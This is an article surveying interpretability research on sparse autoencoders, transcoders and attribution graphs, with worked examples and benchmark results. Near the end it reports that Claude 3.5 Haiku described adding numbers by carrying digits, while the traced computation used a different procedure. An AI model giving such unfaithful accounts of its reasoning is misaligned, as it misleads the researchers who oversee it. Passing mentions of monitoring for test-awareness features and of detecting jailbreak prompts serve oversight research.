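Features can also reveal something nobody thought to check. In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe training classifiers to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. One of the features that best separated the two sets seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by relying on punctuation. The team fixed the data, and doubts it would have noticed the problem with ordinary classifiers alone.

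Anthropic uses SAEs to study transcripts in which its models behave in worrying ways. Researchers look for active features that suggest a more general tendency, such as distress or an awareness of being tested, and can then monitor other transcripts for the same features. The number of activations makes this difficult. If 50 features are active on each token, a 400-token reply produces 20,000 activations, many of which concern only syntax or word choice.

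Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson proposed a solution in the same June 2026 collection as Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improved lens. They average the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation and train an SAE on the averages. The 400-token reply then produces only 50 activations. In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model answered 95 instead of 88. An ordinary SAE's most active features were for digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's most active feature was for wrong answers to number puzzles.

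The team used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge to compare the two kinds of SAE. One test measured how well a set of features identified a turn among ten random ones. Turn-averaged features scored 74% and ordinary features 95%, probably because ordinary features often match particular words in the text. But when asked which set described a turn more completely, the judge chose the turn-averaged features 77% of the time.

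### Lost performance

An SAE's features never reconstruct an activation exactly. Researchers can measure what they miss by running the model on the reconstruction instead of the original activation. In 2024, OpenAI ran this test on GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million features, and the loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Informal estimates at the time put the equivalent figure for most other SAEs between 1% and 10% of the original model's compute. Those figures were for one SAE at one layer, and a circuit of features needs SAEs at several layers.

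This surprised people who had seen reports of SAEs recovering more than 90% of a model's loss. That score compares the damage from inserting the SAE with the damage from setting the whole residual stream to zero at that layer:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2 nats per token, the model with the SAE has a loss of 3, and the model with an empty residual stream has a loss of 13. The SAE recovers 1 − 1/11, or 91%, of the loss, but the score is this high only because the model with an empty residual stream performs so badly. The one-nat rise over the intact model reduces the probability the model gives to the correct next token by 63% (taking the geometric mean).

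Even a small rise in loss can be equivalent to a large cut in training compute, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. For example, suppose loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05 and the intact model's loss is 2 nats. If inserting an SAE raised the loss by 0.1 nats, the probability of the correct token would fall by about 10%, but the model would perform like one trained with 38% of the compute.

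Newer SAEs still lose information. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that another common score, the percentage of variance explained, can conceal how much. In many models, a few entries of the residual stream take enormous values on certain tokens. These "massive activations" can put as much as 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, so an SAE scores well if it reconstructs that direction accurately. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. If $w$ is the dominant direction's share of the variance, the score understates the error in the other directions by a factor of about $1/(1-w)$, which was 890 in this case.

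Their remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. In the models where the direction was strongest, this reduced the damage from inserting the SAE by up to 44%. Other researchers have reduced the damage with a short extra round of training to make the model's predictions with the SAE match its original ones. Making SAEs larger may not be enough to remove the rest. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector, and that larger SAEs mostly fail in the same contexts as smaller ones. The errors therefore have a structure that the features don't capture.

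For steering, however, researchers can avoid the cost altogether. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe an edit that keeps the unexplained part of the activation. If $f$ is the original list of feature activations and $f'$ the edited list, the new activation is

$$z' = z + W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,(f' - f).$$

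When nobody changes a feature, $f' = f$ and the model runs exactly as before. The lost performance is therefore a weak objection to using an SAE to find or steer a single concept, but a strong one to treating the features as a full account of what the model represents, or to concluding that a concept is absent because no feature for it is active. Researchers who build graphs from features have to include error nodes for the part of the model's activations that the features don't explain.

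### Random baselines

If SAEs learn a model's real concepts, an SAE with random parts should do much worse than a normal one. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them.

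When every direction was equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions (3 out of 3,200 for one design). The fourth design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of features active on every input, and it found 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some directions were far rarer than others, TopK found 43% and the other designs 7–9%, nearly all of them common directions. Nobody knows how many directions a real language model uses, so the test may have used too many or too few. But it shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well using the wrong directions.

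The team then trained SAEs with 73,728 features on a real model, Gemma 2 2B. One baseline froze each feature's direction at its random starting value, and another froze the encoder weights, which largely determine when a feature fires. A "soft-frozen" version let the directions change, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The soft-frozen SAE did about as well as a normal one. GPT-4o-mini's descriptions of its features predicted with 88% accuracy which passages would activate a feature, compared with 90% for the normal SAE. In a test of causal editing, researchers replace some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", then check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French. The soft-frozen SAE scored up to 0.78 on this test, and the normal SAE scored 0.72–0.74.

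But a soft-frozen SAE can still learn a lot about the model's concepts while keeping a similarity of 0.8 to random directions. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and in such a large space a random direction $r$ is almost at right angles to the direction $c$ of any particular concept. The mixture $0.8r + 0.6c$ is therefore within the limit but has a similarity of about 0.6 to $c$.

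The fully frozen SAEs are a cleaner comparison, and most of them did clearly worse. They explained 58–60% of the variance, compared with 85% for a normal SAE of the same design, and scored 0.57–0.63 on causal editing. They came close to normal SAEs on sparse probing, where researchers pick the single feature that best predicts a concept such as positive sentiment. With random directions, the accuracy was 0.70, the same as for the normal SAE. An SAE can score well on this test just by being large, since a few of its tens of thousands of features will match almost any concept by chance.

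Korznikov and colleagues call their results a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. That seems right. Their description test used random text for the passages that did not activate a feature, so it has the same weakness as the 95% detection score for Tigges and colleagues' neurons.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained the SAEs as usual but randomised the language model. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of similar size. A language model then described each feature and judged whether marked tokens in a passage activated it. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained models. Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference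 between trained and random one-layer models. Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew.

A random transformer has learned nothing about deception or French history, and its features mostly represent individual tokens. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens. A feature that fires only on "bank" has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers in the trained models, as one would expect if their features were becoming more abstract, but not in the random models.

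An SAE may describe a random model correctly, because a random network can preserve much of the sparse structure of its input. "Fires on the word 'bank'" is an accurate and easily tested description of a feature, but a high average score for such descriptions is not evidence that the SAE has recovered something the model learned.

### Splitting, absorption and the choice of dictionary

A researcher has to choose the number of features before training an SAE, and the choice changes which concepts appear. Bricken and colleagues found that a small dictionary had one feature for text in base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. This effect, called feature splitting, is not necessarily a fault, and the third feature captured a distinction the researchers had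 not expected. But it means that the number of base64 concepts in the model is not obvious.

Absorption is more troublesome. Suppose one feature represents words that start with S and another represents the word "short". Both should be active on "short". If their directions, $s$ and $p$, are at right angles and have length 1, reconstructing $s + p$ takes two active features with a total activation of 2. The SAE can reduce this by tilting the "short" feature to point along $(s + p)/\sqrt{2}$. That feature can then reconstruct $s + p$ alone, with an activation of about 1.41. The "starts with S" feature still activates on "sun" and "seven", but not on "short".

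Training encourages this because it rewards sparsity. A feature that seems to detect deception might not activate on a particular kind of deception that has its own feature, and someone relying on it would find the gap hard to notice. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an inactive feature does not show that the information is absent. Smith and colleagues thought that Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several nested dictionary sizes, had made substantial progress on the problem.

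If there were one correct list of the model's concepts, a large enough SAE might find it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by moving features from a large SAE into a smaller one trained on the same activations. Some features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. Others could replace features that the smaller SAE already had.

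Leask and colleagues also trained an SAE on the feature directions of another SAE, to see whether the features had parts. The feature for "Einstein" broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger dictionaries therefore contain features that are combinations of simpler ones. The simpler ones aren't necessarily the real units, because the breakdown loses some information, and if a model is answering a question about relativity, "Einstein" may well be a more useful unit than "Germany". Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers who don't need a unique list should choose the dictionary size that suits their task.

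Even a very large dictionary can have gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Anthropic's researchers found features for only about 60% of them in a dictionary of 34 million.

Nor do two SAEs of the same size agree. In an earlier study that Delisle and Tan cite, only about 30% of features recurred when researchers trained a second SAE on the same data from a different random start. Delisle and Tan found higher rates for their own SAEs, but the features that seemed most important were the least likely to recur. On average, 47 of GPT-2's 50 most important features had no match in another run. In a random set of 50, about 27 had none. (A match meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.)

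Massive activations were again responsible. Let $v$ be the dominant direction. An SAE can reconstruct it with one feature along $v$, or with two features along $v + u$ and $v - u$, where $u$ is any other direction. In the second case the two $u$ parts cancel, so the reconstruction is perfect, and $u$ can differ between training runs. If a researcher ablates the feature along $v + u$, nothing cancels the other feature's $-u$, and the model performs worse. The ablated feature looks important, but much of the damage comes from the arbitrary $u$ that training happened to produce. When Delisle and Tan removed only the part of a feature that lay outside the dominant direction, they reproduced 88–100% of the damage in the four models they checked.

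Removing the dominant direction before training fixed this problem, with 73–99.5% of the 50 most important features recurring. Penalizing the size of activations in GPT-2's SAEs also raised the figure, from 6.4% to 94.9%. The features that researchers are most likely to study can therefore be stable. However, agreement between whole dictionaries remained at 44–68%. This makes it hard to compare two models by their features, because some differences would appear even if the models were identical.

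### Simple baselines

Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs could do a useful task better than existing methods. The task was to detect harmful requests, including those hidden by a jailbreak, in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as those that only asked the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

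The linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts, meaning it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 99.9% of the time. The team had expected SAEs to have an advantage on these prompts. A linear probe can use every dimension of the residual stream, so it could pick up accidental patterns in the training data, and a classifier that used only a few meaningful features should have been less prone to this.

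Classifiers that used a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. With about 20 features they fitted it well but did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts than probes trained on the original activations, so the SAE was discarding some of the relevant information.

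Harmful intent may be a poor test, because it could be a loose mixture of many concepts that would not be captured by a few features in a good dictionary. The linear probe also benefited from the earlier discovery about question marks, which came from an SAE. Smith and colleagues accept both points but have still decided to give less priority to improving SAEs.

Kantamneni and Engels (2025) compared SAEs with ordinary classifiers more broadly in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They chose conditions in which a dictionary of ready-made concepts should help most, such as very little training data, wrong labels, or new kinds of text. SAEs did better on some datasets, but adding them to the methods a system could choose from did not consistently improve its results. Simple methods could also find flaws in datasets. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how SAEs repeatedly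 looked promising until the team found a stronger baseline.

These results weaken the case for using an SAE when the concept is already known. They do not show that linear probes can replace SAEs when nobody knows which concept to look for, because probes need labelled examples.

Steering is another test of SAE features, and *AxBench* (2025) became the standard benchmark for it. It tests whether a method can make a model include a given concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent answer that leaves out the concept scores 0. SAEs did worse than several simple methods, and plain prompting did best.

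In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the poor scores came largely from the choice of features. *AxBench* relied on automatic labels from Neuronpedia, while they used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag posts by topic. They looked for features that fired often on posts with a particular tag and rarely on others, removed those that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas *AxBench* used one strength for all.

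On several of the sites, the chosen features scored about as well as LoRA, which steers a model by training a small set of additional weights. They still scored lower than prompting. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, the scores were about as low as in *AxBench*.

This is good evidence that SAEs contain useful steering directions. It doesn't show that SAEs are a good way to steer towards any concept a user chooses, because the researchers kept only the concepts with a well-matched feature. Their method also needed labelled data, which removes one of the main advantages of SAEs. The most encouraging result for interpretability was that performance barely changed when they skipped the check on a feature's effect. Features chosen only because they fired on a topic also tended to make the model write about it.

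A simple method again outperformed SAE features in a more recent steering comparison. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test in which researchers tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. The simple method, which added the difference between the average activations for different languages to the residual stream, scored 84.5. The same idea applied to SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

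One reason for these disappointing results may be that researchers spent years optimizing SAEs for the wrong metrics. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluated SAEs on eight measures. Delisle and Tan report that, in this evaluation, a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably improve the measures closer to practical use. Such a benchmark cannot fix current SAEs, but it gives developers better metrics to optimize for.

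### What is represented and what is used

Even an SAE that reconstructed every activation perfectly and beat every baseline would describe only the information present in the activations at one point in the model. It would not show how the model computed that information or whether later layers use it.

Steering does not settle the second point, because turning up a feature can change the output even if the model never uses the information the feature detects. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a counterexample that can be simplified to two numbers. The first, $a$, is 1 when a text is about Paris and 0 otherwise, and no later layer uses it. The second, $b$, is always 0 in normal operation, but the output depends on it. Suppose a feature points along the diagonal, $(1, 1)$. A text about Paris gives the activation $(1, 0)$, which has a positive component along the diagonal, and other texts give $(0,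 0)$, so the feature detects Paris perfectly. Adding $(1, 1)$ to the activation raises $b$, so the feature also steers the output, even though the model never uses the information about Paris.

Ablation is misleading in the same way. Removing the diagonal component from $(1, 0)$ leaves $(0.5, -0.5)$, which changes $b$ and therefore the output. A researcher would still be wrong about how the model works, despite having found a feature with a clear meaning and a causal effect.

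Real models are not usually this awkward, and Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest that a feature's meaning and its effect often agree. But the feature for wrong answers in the number puzzle could mean either that the model had detected its own mistake or that it was imitating texts in which people get such puzzles wrong. A researcher could not tell which from the feature's activation alone, and would have to find out which earlier features produced it on that prompt and which later ones depended on it.

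## The case for tracing the whole computation on a prompt

Knowing which features were active is not enough to explain an output, because two features can look the same and still have different effects. A feature affects the output only through the later parts of the model that use it. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active features that both seemed to represent green. Both fired on the same token, in similar layers, and the texts that activated them most were computer code about the colour green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing.

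The two features differed in what they fed into. The one that mattered was connected to later features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The other was connected to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that web pages use for colours. This suggested that the second feature would matter for questions about hex codes, so the team asked for the hex value of green while suppressing it. The model gave the code for blue.

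To test whether connections help in general, the team collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the features by how likely each was to have changed the answer. The score is 0 if the right feature always ranks first and 1 if it always ranks last, so random guessing averages 0.5.

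| What Opus 4.7 knew about each feature | Score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- |
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it feeds into | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of four, the right feature would move from an average position of about 2.4 to about 2.1, a small gain on a small test. The 0.457 is more striking because it means that, for features chosen to look alike, the usual way of finding out what a feature means was hardly better than guessing for working out what it does.

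The connections in this test were averages over many texts. An attribution graph instead traces the connections on a single prompt, from the input tokens to the output.

### Why SAE features are hard to connect

Such a graph is difficult to build from SAE features, even though researchers already have millions of them. Dunefsky and colleagues explain that an MLP block lies between a feature in one layer and a feature in the next, and its many nonlinearities make the strength of the connection change with the input.

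Suppose an early feature responds to Polish surnames with strength $p$, another responds to citations with strength $c$, and a single neuron between them and a later feature computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(p + c - 1)$. In a citation, where $c = 1$, any increase in $p$ passes through the neuron to the later feature. Outside a citation, where $c = 0$, changing $p$ has no effect while $p$ stays below 1. A researcher who measured the connection on one prompt could therefore find a strong link or none, depending on the prompt. The measurement also wouldn't show whether English surnames activate the later feature. Averaging over many prompts gives a general figure but loses the information about each prompt.

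Transcoders avoid the problem by replacing the MLP. Their training loss is like an SAE's, except that the target is the MLP's output. Suppose feature $i$ has activation $f_i$ and decoder vector $d_i$, and a later feature $j$ has encoder vector $e_j$, the weights that determine how active it is. At a single token position, $i$ then contributes directly to the input of $j$ by

$$f_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j).$$

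No neuron comes between the two features. The activation $f_i$ changes from prompt to prompt, but the dot product depends only on the transcoders' weights.

Transcoder features seem to be about as easy to understand as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 of each from the model Pythia-410M without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. On three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also preserved the model's predictions at least as well as SAEs did for a given number of active features. However, they chose the learning rate to suit the transcoders, so the SAEs might have done better with a different one.

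Researchers have shown that they can work out what a feature does from its connections alone. In one test, they picked a random feature in GPT-2 and did not look at any text that activated it. They traced its inputs back to first-layer features, whose meaning they could read from the tokens that directly activate them. The inputs came from a semicolon at the current token, a year just before it, a surname before that and an opening bracket further back. They guessed that the feature fires on semicolons between citations. When they then looked at the texts that activated it, the strongest examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

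### Training a cross-layer transcoder

The best-known version of the method comes from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, who work at Anthropic. They use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations there are

$$f^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right).$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The reconstruction of that layer's MLP output, $m^{\ell}$, adds up what the features of all layers so far write to it:

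$$\hat m^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k \to \ell} f^{k}.$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty together:

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat m^{\ell} - m^{\ell} \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\, \lVert d_i^{\ell} \rVert\, f_i^{\ell}\right).$$

Here $d_i^{\ell}$ is all of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The penalty is therefore closer to a count of the active features than the sum of activations in an ordinary SAE's loss is.

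A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) makes the graphs shorter by letting features write to many layers. Models often strengthen the same piece of information layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven steps in which every feature represented Copenhagen. The CLT replaced the chain with features in layer 1. In another analogy about capitals, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. However, the original model may actually take the steps that the CLT skips.

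Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. They estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a standard AI chip, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9B version would take about 3,800 hours. Researchers only need to do this training once per model and can then trace as many prompts as they like.

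### From a replacement model to a graph

Replacing every MLP output with the CLT's reconstruction gives a replacement model, which still uses the original attention blocks. Its predictions are often wrong, because each layer's errors change the input to the next. The researchers therefore build a version specific to each prompt they want to explain.

Researchers run the original model on a prompt and record the difference between each MLP's true output and the cross-layer transcoder's (CLT's) reconstruction of it, at every layer and token. They then add these differences to the reconstructions as constants. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but the constants guarantee this even for a very bad CLT. The constants become the graph's error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no inputs of their own.

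The researchers also freeze the attention pattern and the normalization factors at the values they had on the prompt. The attention pattern is how much each token position draws on each earlier one, and the normalization factors are the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream to control its size. With these fixed, attention only multiplies vectors by constant matrices and adds them up, and rescaling becomes division by a constant. The features' thresholds are the only nonlinearity left, so a feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. Because attention is frozen, the graph does not explain why the model attended where it did.

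The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a feature $s$ to a later node $t$ is

$$E_{s \to t} = f_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $f_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much the input to $t$ rises for each unit of that activation. To find $w_{s \to t}$, one adds up every direct route from the decoder vectors of $s$ to the encoder vector of $t$, either along the residual stream or through the frozen attention. In practice, one backward pass through the model gives all the edges into a node at once. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold, so they account for all of it, including whatever comes from error nodes.

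### A worked example

A graph for a prompt that asks which sport Michael Jordan plays might have three nodes. The numbers in this example are invented. Node J is a feature for Michael Jordan with an activation of 4, node K is a later feature for basketball, and node L is the logit for "basketball". The weights are 0.5 from J to K, 0.25 from J to L and 1.5 from K to L.

The edge from J to K is 4 × 0.5 = 2. K has no other input, so its activation is 2 if that is above its threshold. The edges into L are then 4 × 0.25 = 1 from J and 2 × 1.5 = 3 from K, so the logit is 4.

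If one looked only at direct edges, K would seem three times as important as J. But K was active only because of J. To include indirect effects, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. Here K gets all its input from J, while L gets 0.25 from J and 0.75 from K. In a matrix with a row for each receiving node and a column for each source, in the order J, K, L, this is

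$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $A$ by itself gives the strength of every two-step path. The only one here runs from J through K to L and has a strength of 1 × 0.75 = 0.75. Adding up paths of every length gives

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.75 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The bottom row gives the influence on the output, which is 1 for J and 0.75 for K. The sum always comes to an end because edges only run forwards through the model.

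Now suppose that an error node supplied half of K's input. J's influence on the output would fall to 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625, and the other 0.375 would come from the error node, which nobody can interpret.

Influence is calculated from absolute values, so it measures how much a node matters but not whether it makes the output more or less likely. The signs of the edges show that. In Ameisen and colleagues' real graph for this question, the basketball features had positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football".

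### Pruning and grouping

A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the highest-ranked ones that together account for 80% of the total. They prune the edges in a similar way, keeping those that account for 98% of the influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one edge in 500.

They tried several thresholds on a prompt in which the small model must complete the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group". The graph completeness score in this table measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens, counting pruned nodes as errors. Higher scores are better, unlike with the completeness of a circuit.

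| Influence kept | Nodes | Graph completeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A person can read through 55 nodes, but this prompt was short and simple. Pruned graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

Researchers therefore also group features that play the same role on the prompt. In a similar acronym, "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalisation. The acronym depends only on the word's first letter, and all three fed into the same later features, so the team treated them as one unit, or supernode. None of the automatic methods the researchers tried worked well enough, so they group features by hand, and two people could draw different diagrams from the same graph.

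### Testing a graph on the original model

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers change a group of features in the original model and check how later features and the output change. They often set the features to the negative of their original values, or to a larger negative multiple, because setting them to zero may have too little effect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the effect is weak because an intervention captures only part of the mechanism.

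Some successful tests of this kind are uninformative. Suppose that in the graph A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes the output. Suppressing A with attention frozen will almost certainly reduce B, because B receives A's output through fixed weights. The effects on C and the output are the real test, because B might not play the same role in the original model as it does in the graph.

In the Michael Jordan example, the graph had two main paths, one from Michael Jordan to basketball and the other from the words "plays" and "sport" to sports in general. Suppressing the features at the start of either path greatly reduced the logit for "basketball" but affected the other path much less, as expected if the two ran in parallel.

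Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader check on 20 prompts, ablating each feature in the graph and measuring the change in the features after it. The rank correlation between this change and the influence calculated from the graph was 0.72. The influence scores are therefore a reasonable guide to what is worth testing, although predictions from the graph become much less accurate many layers after an intervention.

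### How good the replacement is

When the largest CLT replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs without error correction, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong and those where it was at least 80% confident, since these would be too easy. Even so, a change in half the predictions shows that the features miss a lot.

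The cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of 11.5%, with an average of 88 active features per token. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku was three times as large but had an error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 active features per token.

The team compared CLTs with per-layer transcoders and with the model's own neurons. They set neuron activations below a threshold to zero and tried a range of thresholds. CLTs did best on all the team's measures, including reconstruction error and how well a language model could interpret the units, and both kinds of transcoder did much better than the neurons. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", 61% of the influence on the answer "telephone" came from the prompt's tokens in the CLT's graph, compared with 37% in the per-layer transcoders' graph, and in both graphs the rest came from error nodes.

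The advantage of CLTs over per-layer transcoders is less clear after accounting for training compute, because a CLT with the same number of features needs far more decoder weights. With equal training compute, CLTs were better on some measures and about equal on others. The comparison with neurons also depends on a fairly crude way of choosing which neurons to keep, and Ameisen and colleagues expected graphs of raw neurons to produce plenty of insights.

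### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might do the same, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences.

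The graph contained both a two-step route and a shortcut. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activated a group of features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and this group together activated features that promote "Austin". The shortcut consisted of direct positive edges from Dallas to "Austin".

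The team then suppressed each group of features in the original model:

- With the Dallas features suppressed, the Texas features and those for "Austin" became less active, while the features that promote capitals hardly changed. The model named other state capitals.
- With the "capital" features suppressed, the features that promote capitals and those for "Austin" became less active, while the Texas features hardly changed.
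- With the features that promote capitals suppressed, the model no longer answered with a capital.

The most direct test was to swap the state. The researchers traced the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and found a matching graph, with features for California in place of those for Texas. When they then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

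This is strong evidence that the model can use the state as an intermediate step. If it had only a fixed association between Dallas and Austin, replacing Texas with California should not have produced the capital of California. The experiment does not show how much such an association normally contributes, because the researchers chose the strength of the intervention. Some of their other swaps, which used places that are not US states, needed larger changes to work.

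An SAE alone would probably have shown features for Dallas, Texas, capitals and Austin active on the same prompt. That list fits a model that takes the two-step route, but also one that goes straight from Dallas to Austin and activates Texas only because Dallas is a Texan city. A researcher who suspected the two-step route could have swapped the SAE's Texas feature for its California feature, and the model might well have answered "Sacramento". The list of features would not have shown that the request for a capital and the identity of the state follow separate paths, or that the model also has a shortcut.

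A linear probe could have confirmed that the activations contain the state, but only if a researcher had already thought to look for it. The probe would not have shown whether the model uses the state.

The state is easy to think of in this case, so researchers can tell whether the graph is sensible. That makes Dallas a good check on the method but a poor demonstration that anyone needs it. Lindsey and colleagues accept that simpler tools such as probes may be enough once a researcher has a hypothesis. Their main argument for graphs is that finding the right hypothesis will often be the hardest part.

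### Steps that are harder to guess

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph of its computation led back to features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active on the line break, before the second line had begun. The researchers had expected the model to write most of the second line and look for a rhyme only at the end.

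When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they activated features for a new final word, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. The same change at any other token in the original poem had no effect. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The CLT may have lacked the right features for the others, or the model may not always plan.

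The model also did addition in a surprising way. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the rough size of the answer and another found its last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activated features for sums ending in 5, and these combined with the estimate to give 95. When the team suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size but added 9 to 9. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 should give an answer ending in 2.

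When asked how it got 95, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph contained no such procedure, so the model's explanation would have misled a researcher who relied on it.

The same feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that isn't obviously about addition. In one scientific citation, the model had to predict the year of a journal's 36th volume. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer was 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

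Lindsey and colleagues say that many of their results surprised them, but they did not record their predictions beforehand, so this is a subjective judgement. They also chose to report their successes. They estimate that graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When a graph worked, they usually understood the overall picture within an hour or two, not counting the follow-up tests.

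### Planning in open models

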